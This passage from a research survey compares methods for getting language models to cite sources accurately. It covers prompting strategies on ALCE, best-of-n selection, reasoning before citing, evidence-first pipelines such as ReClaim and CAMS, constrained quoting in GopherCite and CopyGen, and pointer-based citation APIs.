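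Five passages often lack some of the answers that ASQA expects, so Gao and colleagues tried to fit more passages into the prompt. They had ChatGPT either summarize each passage in up to 50 words, with the question in mind, or copy out a single useful span, which they call a snippet. ChatGPT also discarded passages it judged irrelevant. On ASQA, this shortened the passages to about a sixth of their length and made room for ten.

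Another version gave the model summaries of passages and let it request the full text. At each step, the model could request up to three passages, write a sentence of the answer, or stop. Models tended to keep requesting passages without writing anything, so Gao and colleagues made them write a sentence after each request.

In the setup where the model searched while writing, it started with no passages. It wrote a search query, received the best match from the top 100 passages for the question, wrote a sentence citing it, and searched again. Each passage stayed in the prompt for only one step to save space.

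In the last strategy, ChatGPT answered from memory. For each sentence, a retriever then cited the most similar of the top 100 passages.

| Strategy (ChatGPT on ASQA, 2023) | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five full passages | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Ten summaries | 70.0 | 43.3 | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| Ten summaries, can open documents | 69.0 | 39.1 | 73.4 | 66.5 |
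| Ten snippets | 69.8 | 41.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| Searching while writing | 58.7 | 32.4 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| From memory, citations matched afterwards | 52.7 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

The fluency score measures how closely the answers resemble human-written ones. It is sensitive to length, so Gao and colleagues used it mainly to catch badly written output.

The simplest prompt had the best citation scores, and only the summaries and snippets beat it on correctness. Each alternative removed something the model needed for citing. A summary can keep the fact that answers the question but omit other details that the model's sentence mentions or that distinguish one passage from another. Opening the full documents brought recall back up, but correctness fell below the simple prompt's. Gao and colleagues suspected that the full text added little and that models of the time were not good at working in steps.

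Searching while writing failed for a different reason. The model had to write specific queries before seeing any passages, and Gao and colleagues found from reading the outputs that it struggled to do so. *Think&Cite* (2024) adds that with this strategy the model issues queries without considering the quality of the evidence they return. The answers were also short, about 24 words against 40 with the simple prompt, which left less room for the expected facts.

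ChatGPT's answers from memory were nearly as correct as those it wrote with passages. On ELI5's open-ended questions they were more correct, scoring 18.6 compared with 12.0, partly because irrelevant passages distracted the model. But even true answers from memory often didn't resemble any passage in the collection, so the retriever had nothing suitable to attach. Their citation recall on ELI5 was 15.5, compared with 51.1 for the simple prompt.

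The effect of compression on citations varied by dataset. On QAMPARI, where answers are lists, summaries improved citation recall and precision as well as correctness. On ELI5, summaries left citation recall about the same and lowered precision by about two points.

Summaries were also a way around a limit on how much text a model could read, and that limit soon eased. GPT-4, which could read twice as much text as ChatGPT, reached a correctness of 44.4 and a recall of 73.0 with 20 full passages. Both scores are higher than ChatGPT's with ten summaries, although some of the difference is due to GPT-4 being the stronger model. But a version of ChatGPT that could read more text gained nothing from having more than five passages.

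Better passages improved the answers more than they improved the citations. Gao and colleagues also gave ChatGPT five passages from the top 100, chosen by checking which five together contained the most expected answers. Correctness rose from 40.4 to 48.9, but citation recall only from 73.6 to 74.5. In this setting, the search determined how much the model could report, but the quality of its citations depended mostly on the model itself.

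### Choosing the best of four answers

Gao and colleagues sampled four ChatGPT answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatically measured citation recall. On the full ASQA set, this raised citation recall from 73.6 to 84.8 and citation precision from 72.5 to 81.6, while correctness stayed the same. Weaker models gained more, with Vicuna's recall rising from 51.1 to 71.9.

The same entailment checker picked the answers and measured these gains. To find out how much of the improvement was real, Gao and colleagues had people judge the citations in answers to 100 questions from ASQA and 100 from ELI5.

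| Citation recall | First answer | Best of four | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, automatic | 75.3 | 83.9 | 8.6 |
| ASQA, human | 74.7 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| ELI5, automatic | 52.8 | 63.0 | 10.2 |
| ELI5, human | 50.8 | 59.7 | 8.9 |

Before selection, the checker and the human judges differed by less than a point on ASQA. After selection, the checker's score was 4.6 points too high. The checker errs in both directions, and on an ordinary set of answers these errors largely cancel out. Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers favours better-supported answers, but also answers the checker has overrated.

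Selection still helped when humans judged the answers, and on ELI5 the human judges confirmed most of the gain. ChatGPT's first answers on ELI5 were much worse, which left more room for real improvement. The exact proportions are uncertain because each set had only 100 questions. But anyone who uses a checker to select answers needs human judges, or at least a different checker, to measure the result.

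*SelfCite* (2025) applies best-of-n selection to the citations alone, choosing among a model's candidates. This raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5.

### Reasoning before citing

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. It had already improved results in arithmetic and logic when Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Improves Text Generation with Citations in Large Language Models*, applied it to citation. They argued that models cited poorly partly because the prompt told them what to produce but not how to go about it. Their prompt contains one worked example that goes through four steps:

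1. Decide which documents are relevant to the question.
2. For each relevant document, write a statement that answers part of the question, and cite the document.
3. Where two statements say the same thing, keep one and give it the citations of both.
4. Put the statements in order and join them into an answer.

The second step probably matters most for citation, because the model writes each statement from a single document and doesn't have to identify the source afterward.

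Ji and colleagues added a check for missing citations. A short program finds sentences without a citation, and the same model adds one if it can find a supporting document. On ASQA, only 0.5% to 4.5% of sentences needed this step, so it added little work. The check could also make citations worse, because when the answer was that the documents didn't contain the information, the model tended to cite all of them.

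They tested both additions on six open models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. The results for LLaMA-2-70B on ASQA show how much each addition contributed.

| Prompt (LLaMA-2-70B, 2024) | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary worked example | 38.8 | 63.7 | 58.1 |
| With the missing-citation check | 39.6 | 63.3 | 58.9 |
| With reasoning steps | 42.6 | 69.1 | 67.9 |
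| With both | 43.9 | 70.2 | 69.8 |

For this model, nearly all of the improvement came from the reasoning steps. The check helped the 13-billion-parameter version more, raising recall by 3.2 points on its own, compared with 4.5 for reasoning. With both additions, the largest model came close to ChatGPT's 73.6 and 72.5.

The method was sensitive to wording. Ji and colleagues described the same four steps in five different ways and got clearly different scores for citations, correctness and fluency. Part of the measured gain may therefore depend on wording that suited these models.

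*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results for chain-of-thought citation on a newer small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model's answers to ALCE's questions contained 37% of the expected citations and scored 21% on a combined measure of precision and recall. These figures are not comparable with Ji and colleagues', because Saxena and colleagues counted matches with a fixed list, while ALCE's own scores accept any passage that supports the statement.

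Saxena and colleagues found that retrieval made the largest difference. On FEVER, a collection of claims to check against evidence, adding retrieval to a bare citation prompt raised the combined score from 27% to 77%. On LongBench-Cite, it raised the share of expected citations from 11% to 58%.

### "According to" prompting

In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) tried a prompt with no passages. They added a phrase to the question, such as an instruction to use only information attributable to Wikipedia, hoping the model would repeat more of what it had memorised from that source. They reasoned that text copied from a trusted source is less likely to be invented. The output has no citations in the usual sense, since a reader learns at most which collection the text is supposed to come from.

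Weller and colleagues created the QUIP-Score to measure copying. It is the percentage of all 25-character sequences in an answer, each about five words long, that appear word for word in the chosen collection. Wikipedia pages scored 99.9%, while random documents from a large, varied training collection scored 17%. Paraphrases don't count, so the score underestimates how much of an answer has a basis in the source.

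The effect on ChatGPT was consistent but modest. The best phrase raised the score from 32.8 to 37.0 on Natural Questions and from 24.1 to 28.0 on ELI5. Asking for information from Reddit lowered the Natural Questions score to 26.5, which suggests that the model responded to the meaning of the phrase and not just to a longer prompt. Increases across the models and datasets ranged from 5% to 105%. Most were under 20%, and the largest came from FLAN-T5 on ELI5. The smallest models gained nothing or quoted less.

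The method also worked with other sources. Asking ChatGPT to answer according to the US tax code raised the score on a set of tax cases from 4.4 to 13.3 and accuracy from 52% to 55%. Accuracy changed little elsewhere, though some phrases that demanded a direct quote lowered it. One reduced the share of correct answers on Natural Questions from 32.9% to 27.6%.

Answers with more copied text were less likely to contain hallucinations. Weller and colleagues scored answers by how much text they copied and checked 50 in each of four score ranges. They found hallucinations in about 20% of those scoring below 0.5, but in only 6% of those above 0.75. This doesn't prove that quoting made the answers more accurate, because models also quote more about well-known subjects, on which they tend to be right anyway.

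Copied text can also accompany a wrong answer. When asked to complete Smokey the Bear's slogan "Remember, only you can...", one model answered "Only you can remember" instead of "prevent forest fires". With the Wikipedia prompt, it gave the same answer, and its explanation of memory matched Wikipedia better than the one it gave without the prompt. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) used the same score to train a model to quote more without needing the prompt.

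### Newer models

In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) tested 18 models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with only an instruction to cite and three worked examples. Each prompt contained 20 documents, and they knew in advance which ones held the evidence, so they could score citations without an entailment checker. They counted only questions the model answered correctly, because no citation can support a wrong answer. The table shows the average share of the necessary documents that each model cited.

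| Model | One document needed (RepliQA) | Two to four needed (MuSiQue) | Usually two needed (NeoQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

Prompting is essentially enough to get all but the smallest models to cite correctly when one document supports the answer, but every model leaves out some of the necessary documents when the answer depends on several. Suppose a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. Models usually cite the document with the date but often omit the one that identifies the capital, so a reader can't confirm the answer from the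 citation alone.

Models don't leave out a document simply because it doesn't contain the answer. They cited almost perfectly on yes-or-no questions, where the evidence never literally says "yes" or "no". On NeoQA, most of them also did better when they had to calculate the time between two events than when one document stated the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that an exact match draws the model's attention to one document and away from the others.

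On MuSiQue, a retriever given the question and the correct answer found 70.4% of the necessary documents, a larger share than 13 of the 18 models cited. Having the correct answer every time was an advantage, but the models were scored only on questions they had answered correctly. For most models, the first citation was the most reliable, although the GPT models' citations were precise throughout.

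These results don't measure how much models have improved since ChatGPT scored 73.6 on ASQA, because the answers here are only a few words long, while an ASQA answer has several sentences that each need support. Recent models don't necessarily cite well when only prompted. On ASQA, *FineRef* (2026) reports citation F1 scores of 49.9 and 55.6 for two prompted models, well below the F1 of 73 calculated from ChatGPT's recall and precision. Fine-tuning on a few examples raised the two models' scores to 55.0 and 62.6 but slightly lowered correctness.

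There is less evidence on whether longer instructions and worked examples still help. Buchmann and Gurevych gave every model three examples, so their results don't show how the models would have done without them. The results also don't settle whether reasoning before answering improves citations. Many of the models that reason first scored well, but Phi-4, which does not, scored 75.4 on MuSiQue, while Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model of similar size, scored 69.7.

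*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on supplying legal case citations from memory, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100. Telling the models to admit uncertainty prevented some confidently invented citations, but the citations they did give were no more accurate.

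## Does choosing the evidence before writing improve citations?

The reasoning prompt that Ji and colleagues tested had the model write each statement from a single document. Several research groups have built systems around this idea. These systems select the evidence for a sentence and then write the sentence from it, so the citation is known in advance. The citation is good only if the sentence stays within that evidence, and a good answer also requires that the selected evidence contain what the question needs.

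### Selecting, grouping and writing

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divided the work into three steps:

1. The model reads the documents and copies out the spans it will use. A span is a stretch of text, often shorter than a sentence. A program looks for each span in the documents and discards any it can't find.
2. The model sorts the spans into ordered groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
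3. The model writes one sentence per group, in a separate call each time. It sees the group's spans, highlighted in their documents, and the sentences it has already written.

Each sentence then cites the spans in its group. If the question is why airlines cancel flights after a volcanic eruption, one group might combine a span about ash melting inside jet engines with a span about closed airspace from another article.

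Slobodkin and colleagues mostly used Google's Gemini with a few worked examples for each step and no further training. In the version that human judges rated, the model did the second and third steps in one response. The baseline was Gemini with an ALCE-style prompt, which has the model cite whole documents as it writes.

| Task | Method | Sentences fully supported (human judges) | Time to check | Cited text per sentence |
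|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Cite while writing | 89.3% | 47 seconds | 844 tokens |
| News summaries | Evidence first | 79.9% | 22 seconds | 75 tokens |
| Long answers to questions | Cite while writing | 87.6% | 59 seconds | 2,153 tokens |
| Long answers to questions | Evidence first | 94.4% | 35 seconds | 48 tokens |

Choosing the evidence first improved support for answers to questions but reduced it for summaries. The comparison puts the evidence-first method at a disadvantage, because a whole document is more likely to contain everything a sentence mentions than a span of a few dozen words. Of the 109 sentences that judges found unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the highlighted span or in an adjacent one. The model probably included these details because it could see the text around the highlighted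 spans while writing.

On questions, the advantage appears much larger by automatic scoring, with 89.3% of sentences supported compared with 49.8% for the baseline, but human judges found a gap of only 7 points. The entailment checker may have been less accurate on the baseline's citations, which averaged over 2,000 tokens.

Slobodkin and colleagues also fine-tuned PRIMERA, a summarisation model with 447 million parameters, for each step. The training data for summaries matched parts of human-written news summaries to parts of the source articles. The training data for questions came from cited answers that human annotators had checked. The checker found support for 64.4% of this model's summary sentences and 52.7% of its answer sentences, compared with 79.5% and 78.7% for Gemini doing the same three steps. They attribute the difference to Gemini's size and its better handling of long texts.

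### Quoting first in a single response

A simpler design has one model write the evidence and the answer in the same response. FRONT, a training method from 2024, teaches a model to quote supporting text from the passages before it answers. In the reported results, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, fine-tuned with FRONT on machine-generated examples, had citation scores on ALCE that were on average 14% better than those of the comparison methods.

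In *Ground Every Sentence*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024) later tested FRONT against their own method, ReClaim. FRONT's citation recall was lower than that of ChatGPT with ALCE's prompt on ASQA (72.2 vs. 74.5) but higher on ELI5 (64.0 vs. 57.8). FRONT gave more of the expected answers than ChatGPT on ASQA (56.5% vs. 48.9%) but fewer on ELI5 (18.1% vs. 21.3%). The training therefore brought a small open model roughly level with a much larger one.

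In ReClaim, the model copies one or more sentences from the passages, writes a claim based on them, then repeats both steps. To train it, Xia and colleagues collected about 13,200 examples from ELI5 and WebGLM-QA, another set of long answers. A 405-billion-parameter Llama model split each answer into clauses and found the smallest set of source sentences that supported each clause. An entailment checker then removed weak matches.

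They tried the format in three ways with Llama-3-8B. ExpertQA, the third test set, contains questions curated by specialists.

| Method (Llama-3-8B) | Citation recall: ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA | Correctness: ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE's prompt | 54.7 | 42.8 | 51.4 | 55.2 | 20.5 | 20.2 |
| Prompt to alternate evidence and claims | 77.7 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 50.7 | 17.9 | 12.6 |
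| One fine-tuned model, one pass | 68.2 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 53.3 | 19.9 | 16.4 |
| Two fine-tuned models, taking turns | 92.1 | 89.9 | 90.1 | 53.5 | 17.8 | 14.0 |

Asking the model to alternate between copying evidence and writing claims raised citation recall by 23 to 36 points without any training. ChatGPT gained much less, and its recall on ASQA fell by two points. Fine-tuning one model to produce both the evidence and the claims in a single pass made citations worse than prompting alone. Xia and colleagues concluded that this training had failed to teach the model to rely only on the evidence it had just copied.

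The best version from Xia and colleagues uses two models. One reads all the passages and selects the evidence. The other writes the claim and is given only the selected sentences and the answer so far, so it can't use details from the rest of the passages. This restricted writer accounts for most of the gain. When they let an untrained Llama select the evidence and kept the trained writer, citation recall on ASQA was still 89.6.

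Restricting the writer too much makes the answer less correct. In another variant, an untrained Llama summarised each piece of selected evidence without seeing the rest of the answer. Citation recall on ASQA rose to 94.5, but correctness fell from 53.5 to 33.0.

ReClaim's reported accuracy of about 90% is probably too high, because the checker that filtered its training examples also graded its results. For ASQA and ELI5, the researchers also used the passages that ALCE had picked out as containing the most expected answers, which made selection easier than it would be in practice. On ExpertQA, where they used ordinary search results, citation recall stayed high, but correctness was nearly a third lower than ChatGPT's. ReClaim's correctness was 6% lower than ChatGPT's on average, which includes an improvement on ASQA.

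### Planning an answer as a list of questions

In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) had the model plan its answer as a series of smaller questions. For example, if asked what is special about the pulmonary arteries and veins, it might plan to answer what the arteries carry and then what the veins carry. The model writes the plan and the cited answer in one pass.

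In one version, the model makes up the questions itself. In the other, a separate program first attaches to each passage five questions that the passage could answer. The model then copies its plan from these questions, which links each part of the plan to a particular passage.

Fierro and colleagues fine-tuned LongT5, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 6,599 examples from AQuAMuSe, which pairs search questions with web passages and summaries from Wikipedia. An entailment model had added the citations to the training summaries. The table shows the results on AQuAMuSe's test set, with human judgements for 50 examples.

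| Plan | Sentences supported, automatic | Fully supported, human judges | Overlap with the reference summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 46.9% | 63.7 |
| Questions the model wrote | 74.2% | 49.4% | 63.5 |
| Questions copied from the passages | 74.4% | 58.3% | 73.0 |

The benefit seems to come from tying the plan to the passages, since questions that the model made up hardly helped. A practical drawback is that every passage needs its own questions before the model can start.

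On ALCE, Fierro and colleagues could test only the version that writes its own questions. Its citation F1 was 77.8 on ASQA and 60.9 on ELI5, ahead of ChatGPT, but only 10.8 on QAMPARI, where the answers are lists. Its answers were also less complete than ChatGPT's. Its correctness score was 33.8 on ASQA, compared with ChatGPT's 40.4, and 5.2 on ELI5, compared with 12.0. Fierro and colleagues didn't test a LongT5 without a plan on ALCE, and they suspect that the good citations came from training on cited examples.

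In another experiment, the model wrote answers without citations, which were then inferred from the plan. If a question came from passage 3, the matching sentence would cite passage 3. The share of supported sentences fell from 74.4% to 63.8%. The passages answered 98% of the planned questions, but the model often wrote sentences that went beyond them. In this system, citations were more accurate when the model wrote them along with each sentence than when they were fixed in advance.

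### Testing the order of writing and citing

All these systems differ from their baselines in several ways at once, so their results don't show how much choosing the evidence first matters. Guan (2026) tested this more directly in *Attributable by Construction* with CAMS, a system for summarising several documents.

CAMS uses Claude Opus 4.8 to break each document into short facts that make sense on their own, each with a verbatim quote. A program finds the quote in the document and records its position. CAMS groups facts that mean the same thing, even if they come from different documents, and gives each group an identifier. A small model selects the groups worth including. The language model rewrites their facts as a summary, ending each sentence with the identifiers of the groups it used. An entailment model checks whether the cited text supports each sentence, and CAMS repairs or drops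 sentences that fail.

For comparison, Guan built a version with the same facts, groups, selection and rewriting, but the model wrote its sentences without identifiers. An entailment model then searched the same groups for evidence to cite.

| CAMS on news summaries | Citation precision | Citation recall | Spans cited per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers written with each sentence | 84 | 81 | 1.8 |
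| Citations attached afterwards | 79 | 78 | 1.3 |

Guan considers the two precision scores close. A clearer difference is that 11% of the sentences in the second version received no citation, because no group matched them well enough. The search also tended to pick a single group even when a sentence drew on several. Guan concludes that attaching citations first does less to improve accuracy than to guarantee that every sentence points to a specific piece of source text. In the standard version, CAMS removes any sentence without a valid identifier, so the guarantee would hold even with a weak model, but it doesn't ensure that the text supports the sentence.

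Even the five-point difference may not be due to the order. Guan's list of the parts that both versions share doesn't mention the final check, and without that check the standard version's precision is only 77. If the version that cites afterwards had no final check, it was slightly more precise than the standard version without one.

Both versions also selected their evidence before writing. The experiment therefore tests when a system should attach its citations, not how much selecting evidence first improves them. Guan's other comparisons favour selection, but they compare whole systems that differ in many ways. Attribute First had a citation precision of 76, compared with 59 for an ordinary prompt with the same language model.

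The grouping step has a clearer benefit. For facts that two or more documents supported, CAMS found 64% of the supporting sources, compared with 38% for Attribute First. Without grouping, CAMS found only 31%.

### When the sources disagree

A system that collects evidence before writing can also check it for contradictions. CAMS looks for pairs of facts that resemble each other or share a name or number, then uses an entailment model to mark the pairs in which one fact contradicts the other. The summary then presents both sides, each with its own citation.

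In Guan's example, several articles cover the recall of a contaminated drug. One reports the company's statement that the impurity came from a supplier, while another reports that investigators traced it to the company's plant in Ohio. The ordinary prompt produced a summary that mentioned only the supplier.

Guan measured how well summaries capture conflicts between sources, using DiverseSumm, a collection of 245 news stories with conflicting coverage. A conflict counted only if the summary gave both sides and attributed each to a document that stated it. Summaries from CAMS included 61% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for Attribute First and 18% for the ordinary prompt. Attribute First has no step for detecting contradictions, so its low score suggests that selecting evidence isn't enough by itself to capture conflicts. CAMS still missed more than a third of them, and in a separate test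 its entailment model recognised only 65% of contradictions.

### Misstated evidence and poor selection

Even when a citation is chosen before writing, the cited text may not support the sentence. Human judges found 89% of CAMS's claims fully supported, compared with 82% for Attribute First and 68% for the ordinary prompt. About one in nine of CAMS's claims was therefore unsupported or only partly supported, despite the guarantee and the final check.

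Guan found that about 10% of the extracted facts did not follow from their own quotes, although filtering reduced this to 6%. In 12% of cases, the model made a mistake when filling in missing context, for example by replacing "he" with the wrong person's name. The program also matched 4% of quotes to the wrong place in a document, where the same words appeared in a different context. Exact copying does not prevent these errors, because a fact drawn from an exact quote can still be wrong.

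Omissions are harder for a reader to notice. CAMS's extraction step found 81% of the important facts in the human-written summaries, so the rest were lost before selection began. The selector then loses more. When Guan replaced it, on a second news collection, with one that had access to the facts in the reference summary, overlap with that summary rose from 30.9 to 33.1, with no change to the other steps.

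The order in which the model receives evidence also matters. An experiment in *Financial Evidence Crowding* (2026) reordered the retrieved evidence without changing the language model or its prompt. Answers became more accurate and citation recall rose. The share of responses with unsupported claims fell by 8.3 percentage points on 120 questions about company filings and by 2.2 points on 1,047 financial questions.

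A system can compensate for poorly selected evidence by also drafting an answer from the retrieved passages. *VeriCite* (2025) writes such a draft, separately collects statements from selected evidence, and combines the two after checking both for support. On ASQA, correctness dropped substantially when the final answer used only the draft or only the selected evidence, because each contained correct answers that the other missed.

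## Can a model be held to the exact words of its source?

Many of the systems described so far show the reader a quotation, which helps only if the words are in the source. A language model writes a quote one token at a time, so it can change a word or continue past the source text with words of its own. Developers can prevent this in three ways. They can restrict the model to tokens that continue a string in the source. They can let it write freely, compare the quote with the source, and reject any quote that differs. Or they can have the model write only a pointer, such as a sentence number, and use software to insert the text.

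### Allowing only words from the source

Menick and colleagues ran a small program alongside GopherCite to restrict which tokens the model could produce. The model marked off its claim, the page title and the quote with markers, each made of a percent sign and a bracket, and the program changed its rules at each marker. It allowed any token in the claim, then required the exact title of one of the pages in the prompt, followed by the start of a quote. Inside the quote, it allowed only tokens that continued a stretch of text from those pages, began a new stretch, or closed the quote.

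Before each token, Gopher scores all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher probability. The program removes the tokens that the restriction forbids, and the model chooses among the rest. Suppose the question is when a bridge opened, and the page reads: "The ferry opened in 1921. The bridge opened in 1966 and replaced the ferry." For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token.

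| Quote so far | Next words that continue it | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | any word on the page | Picks "The" |
| The | "ferry" or "bridge" | Picks "bridge" |
| The bridge | "opened" | Has one option |
| The bridge opened | "in" | Has one option |
| The bridge opened in | "1966" | Writes "1966" even if it gave "1965" a higher score |
| The bridge opened in 1966 | "and" | Closes the quote instead |

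The table leaves out two other options inside a quote, closing it early and starting a new stretch.

This procedure guarantees that a quote matches the source word for word, but not that the model quotes the right passage. If the quote began with "opened in", the procedure would allow either 1921 or 1966 to follow. The restriction can even lead a model to the wrong sentence. Suppose the model is about to write "The crossing opened in 1966", which is a correct paraphrase. The program rules out "crossing", and if "ferry" has the next highest score, the quote can only continue with "opened in 1921".

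Joining separate fragments into one quote adds another risk. The worked examples in GopherCite's prompt did this with dots, but fragments that each match the source exactly can combine into a false statement, such as "The bridge … opened in 1921".

The program was a prototype, so Menick and colleagues also checked finished quotes during reinforcement learning. They deducted points if the quote differed from the source in anything other than capitalization, if the title was wrong, or if a part was missing.

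### Exact words and the right words

The restriction mattered most before fine-tuning, since fine-tuning alone got GopherCite to quote exactly about 75% of the time. With only a few worked examples in its prompt, Gopher chose reasonable evidence but had trouble copying it exactly, especially when the quote was long.

Menick and colleagues tested this untrained version, with the restriction, on questions from ELI5. Raters found 20.7% of its answers plausible and supported, compared with 42.1% for the prompted baseline mentioned earlier, in which a text-matching program found the evidence after Gopher had answered. Both showed raters text taken from the source, so they differed only in their answers and in which text accompanied them.

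The 20.7% shows that a system can quote exactly and still support its answers badly. The comparison doesn't show that the restriction itself did harm, because the baseline had eight attempts to choose from and showed raters at least three sentences of evidence. Training and selection with the reward model later raised the figure from 20.7% to 66.9% through better claims and better-chosen quotes, which the restriction could not produce.

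Recent models have a similar problem. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find and copy clauses from contracts, evidence from scientific articles, blocks of Python code, and random strings that look like encryption keys. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, apart from harmless differences in spacing. The first four rows of the table show average results for three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

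| Exact matches (%) | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| Only tokens that continue the source | 0.0 | 62.5 | 89.4 | 54.5 | 51.6 |
| CopyGen | 23.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the task | 95.0 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 81.3 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ordinary writing | 56.0 | 77.2 | 97.4 | 99.2 | 82.5 |

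Restricting which tokens the model could output helped with code but left the average unchanged. It failed completely on contracts, where the clauses had to be placed in a structured data format that was not part of the source. More generally, Zhang and colleagues explain that such a rule does not identify where the requested text starts and stops. In one case, a model asked for a laboratory procedure copied the first sentence and stopped before the one about the control cells.

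The scores combine copying errors with errors in choosing what to copy, because a perfect copy of the wrong clause also fails. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 99.2% of the random strings correctly but only 56.0% of the contract clauses. Random strings test copying most directly, since they have no meaning to help the model guess the next character. The model's failures on contracts therefore probably had more to do with picking the clauses, finding where they start and end, or following the format than with copying.

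CopyGen, Zhang and colleagues' own method, adds a small trained component that helps determine when to stop copying. At each step, CopyGen takes the score of the next token in the source and subtracts the highest score of any other token. This difference is usually large when the model is copying correctly, and close to zero when it is about to make a slip or run past the end of the passage. The trained component adjusts the difference up or down based on the model's internal state, and copying continues as long as the result is positive. Without the adjustment, accuracy fell back to about the level of ordinary writing. Adding a fixed amount each time hardly helped, because slips and true endings can produce the same difference.

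CopyGen also made the models about 15 times faster, because it can accept a long stretch of text in one step. But fine-tuning on 658 to 2,250 examples of each task improved accuracy more, especially on contracts. As with GopherCite, most of the improvement came from teaching the model what to copy.

### Checking the quote or replacing it with a pointer

Comparing a finished quote with the source is simpler than restricting tokens and works even when a developer can't access the model's scores. WebGPT and *Attribute First, then Generate* checked their quotes this way.

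At GopherCite's success rate of 75%, a quarter of quotes would need another attempt. If attempts succeeded independently, four tries would leave about one quote in 250 without an exact version. Long quotes fail more often, though, so the failures would probably cluster in the same answers. A developer also has to decide what counts as a match, because a strict comparison rejects a quote over a line break and a loose one may let a changed word through.

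A model that points to a passage in its source doesn't have to copy the words. Anthropic (2025) released this option in January 2025 as Citations, a feature for developers who build on its Claude models. That month, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's new Citations API* that the feature needed "quite a bit of assembly" to be useful.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Citations*, the developer supplies documents with the question, and the software cuts plain text and PDFs into sentences. Claude writes an answer and marks its citations in a fixed internal format. The software reads these marks, looks up the sentences and attaches their text and location to the matching part of the answer. If the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and Claude writes that the grass is green, the citation contains the first sentence and its position, characters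 0 to 20. For PDFs, the location is a page range. Claude can cite several consecutive sentences at once.

Developers can instead pass in their own blocks of text, which the software leaves as they are. The software cannot cite images or scanned pages without readable text. Sending documents as numbered pieces slightly increases the amount of text the model reads, but the developer doesn't pay for the quoted words as output, since the model never writes them.

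Anthropic promises that every citation will contain a valid pointer to the supplied documents, but not that every claim will have a citation. In its documentation, for example, it advises developers who ask Claude to extract a list of values to check that each value has a citation. It also warns that a request for only structured data may produce few citations or none.

Evidence on quality comes from Anthropic and its customers. Anthropic reported that the feature improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most systems that developers had built themselves. Endex, a customer that makes software for financial firms, said invented sources and formatting problems fell from 10% to 0%, and answers contained 20% more references. The drop to zero is plausible because a pointer system should eliminate invented sources, but it doesn't show how often the cited sentences supported the claims.

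Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, went further and removed the written answer. Their system searches more than 100,000 research papers on language technology and returns only passages from them. A model with 150 million parameters labels each token of a retrieved section as evidence or not, and software copies the stretches labelled as evidence. The paper calls this "hallucination-free", which is true of the wording.

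Choosing the right words remained difficult. On 100 query-section pairs, annotators had marked about 65% of the words the small model returned, and the model found about 45% of all the marked words. Its F1 of 53.6 was still higher than the 48.7 of the best general language model tested. For a query about the number of "downsampled" training examples in hate speech detection, four of the systems returned passages about a dataset's size and labels that contained nothing about downsampling.

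The test set has only 20 queries, and the researchers marked the evidence themselves. Recski and colleagues also describe how much the right answer can vary. For one query, the annotators cut a 4,700-character section to a single 92-character sentence, while they kept three quarters of another section. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore be reasonable alternatives.

### What an exact quotation can get wrong

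All three methods rule out invented quotations, provided the software works. They also make other errors easier to find, because a reader can search the source for the quoted words. But a quotation can be exact and true and still mislead. Suppose a company report says, "Sales rose 40% this year. The whole increase came from buying a competitor." Asked whether customers are buying more of the company's existing products, a system answers yes and quotes only the first sentence, which is accurate but doesn't support the answer.

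The missing context can also be a few words in the same sentence. When asked whether microwave ovens destroy nutrients, GopherCite answered that microwaving might promote nutrient retention. The page it quoted limited this to "some cases". GopherCite left that limit out of its claim but included it in the quote, so a careful reader could notice the omission. Raters still marked the claim as supported. A quote that started a few words later would have been just as exact but would have omitted the limit. Citing whole sentences prevents this, but it wouldn't help in the sales example, where the qualification is in the next sentence.

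In other answers, the quote was fair but the conclusion didn't follow from it. Asked for the most famous building in Rennes, GopherCite named the cathedral. Its quote confirmed that the cathedral is in Rennes and has been a protected monument since 1906, but not that it is famous. Asked for a town on the River Aire with a rugby league team, GopherCite answered Castleford and quoted a sentence about the team that didn't mention the river. Raters marked both answers as unsupported.

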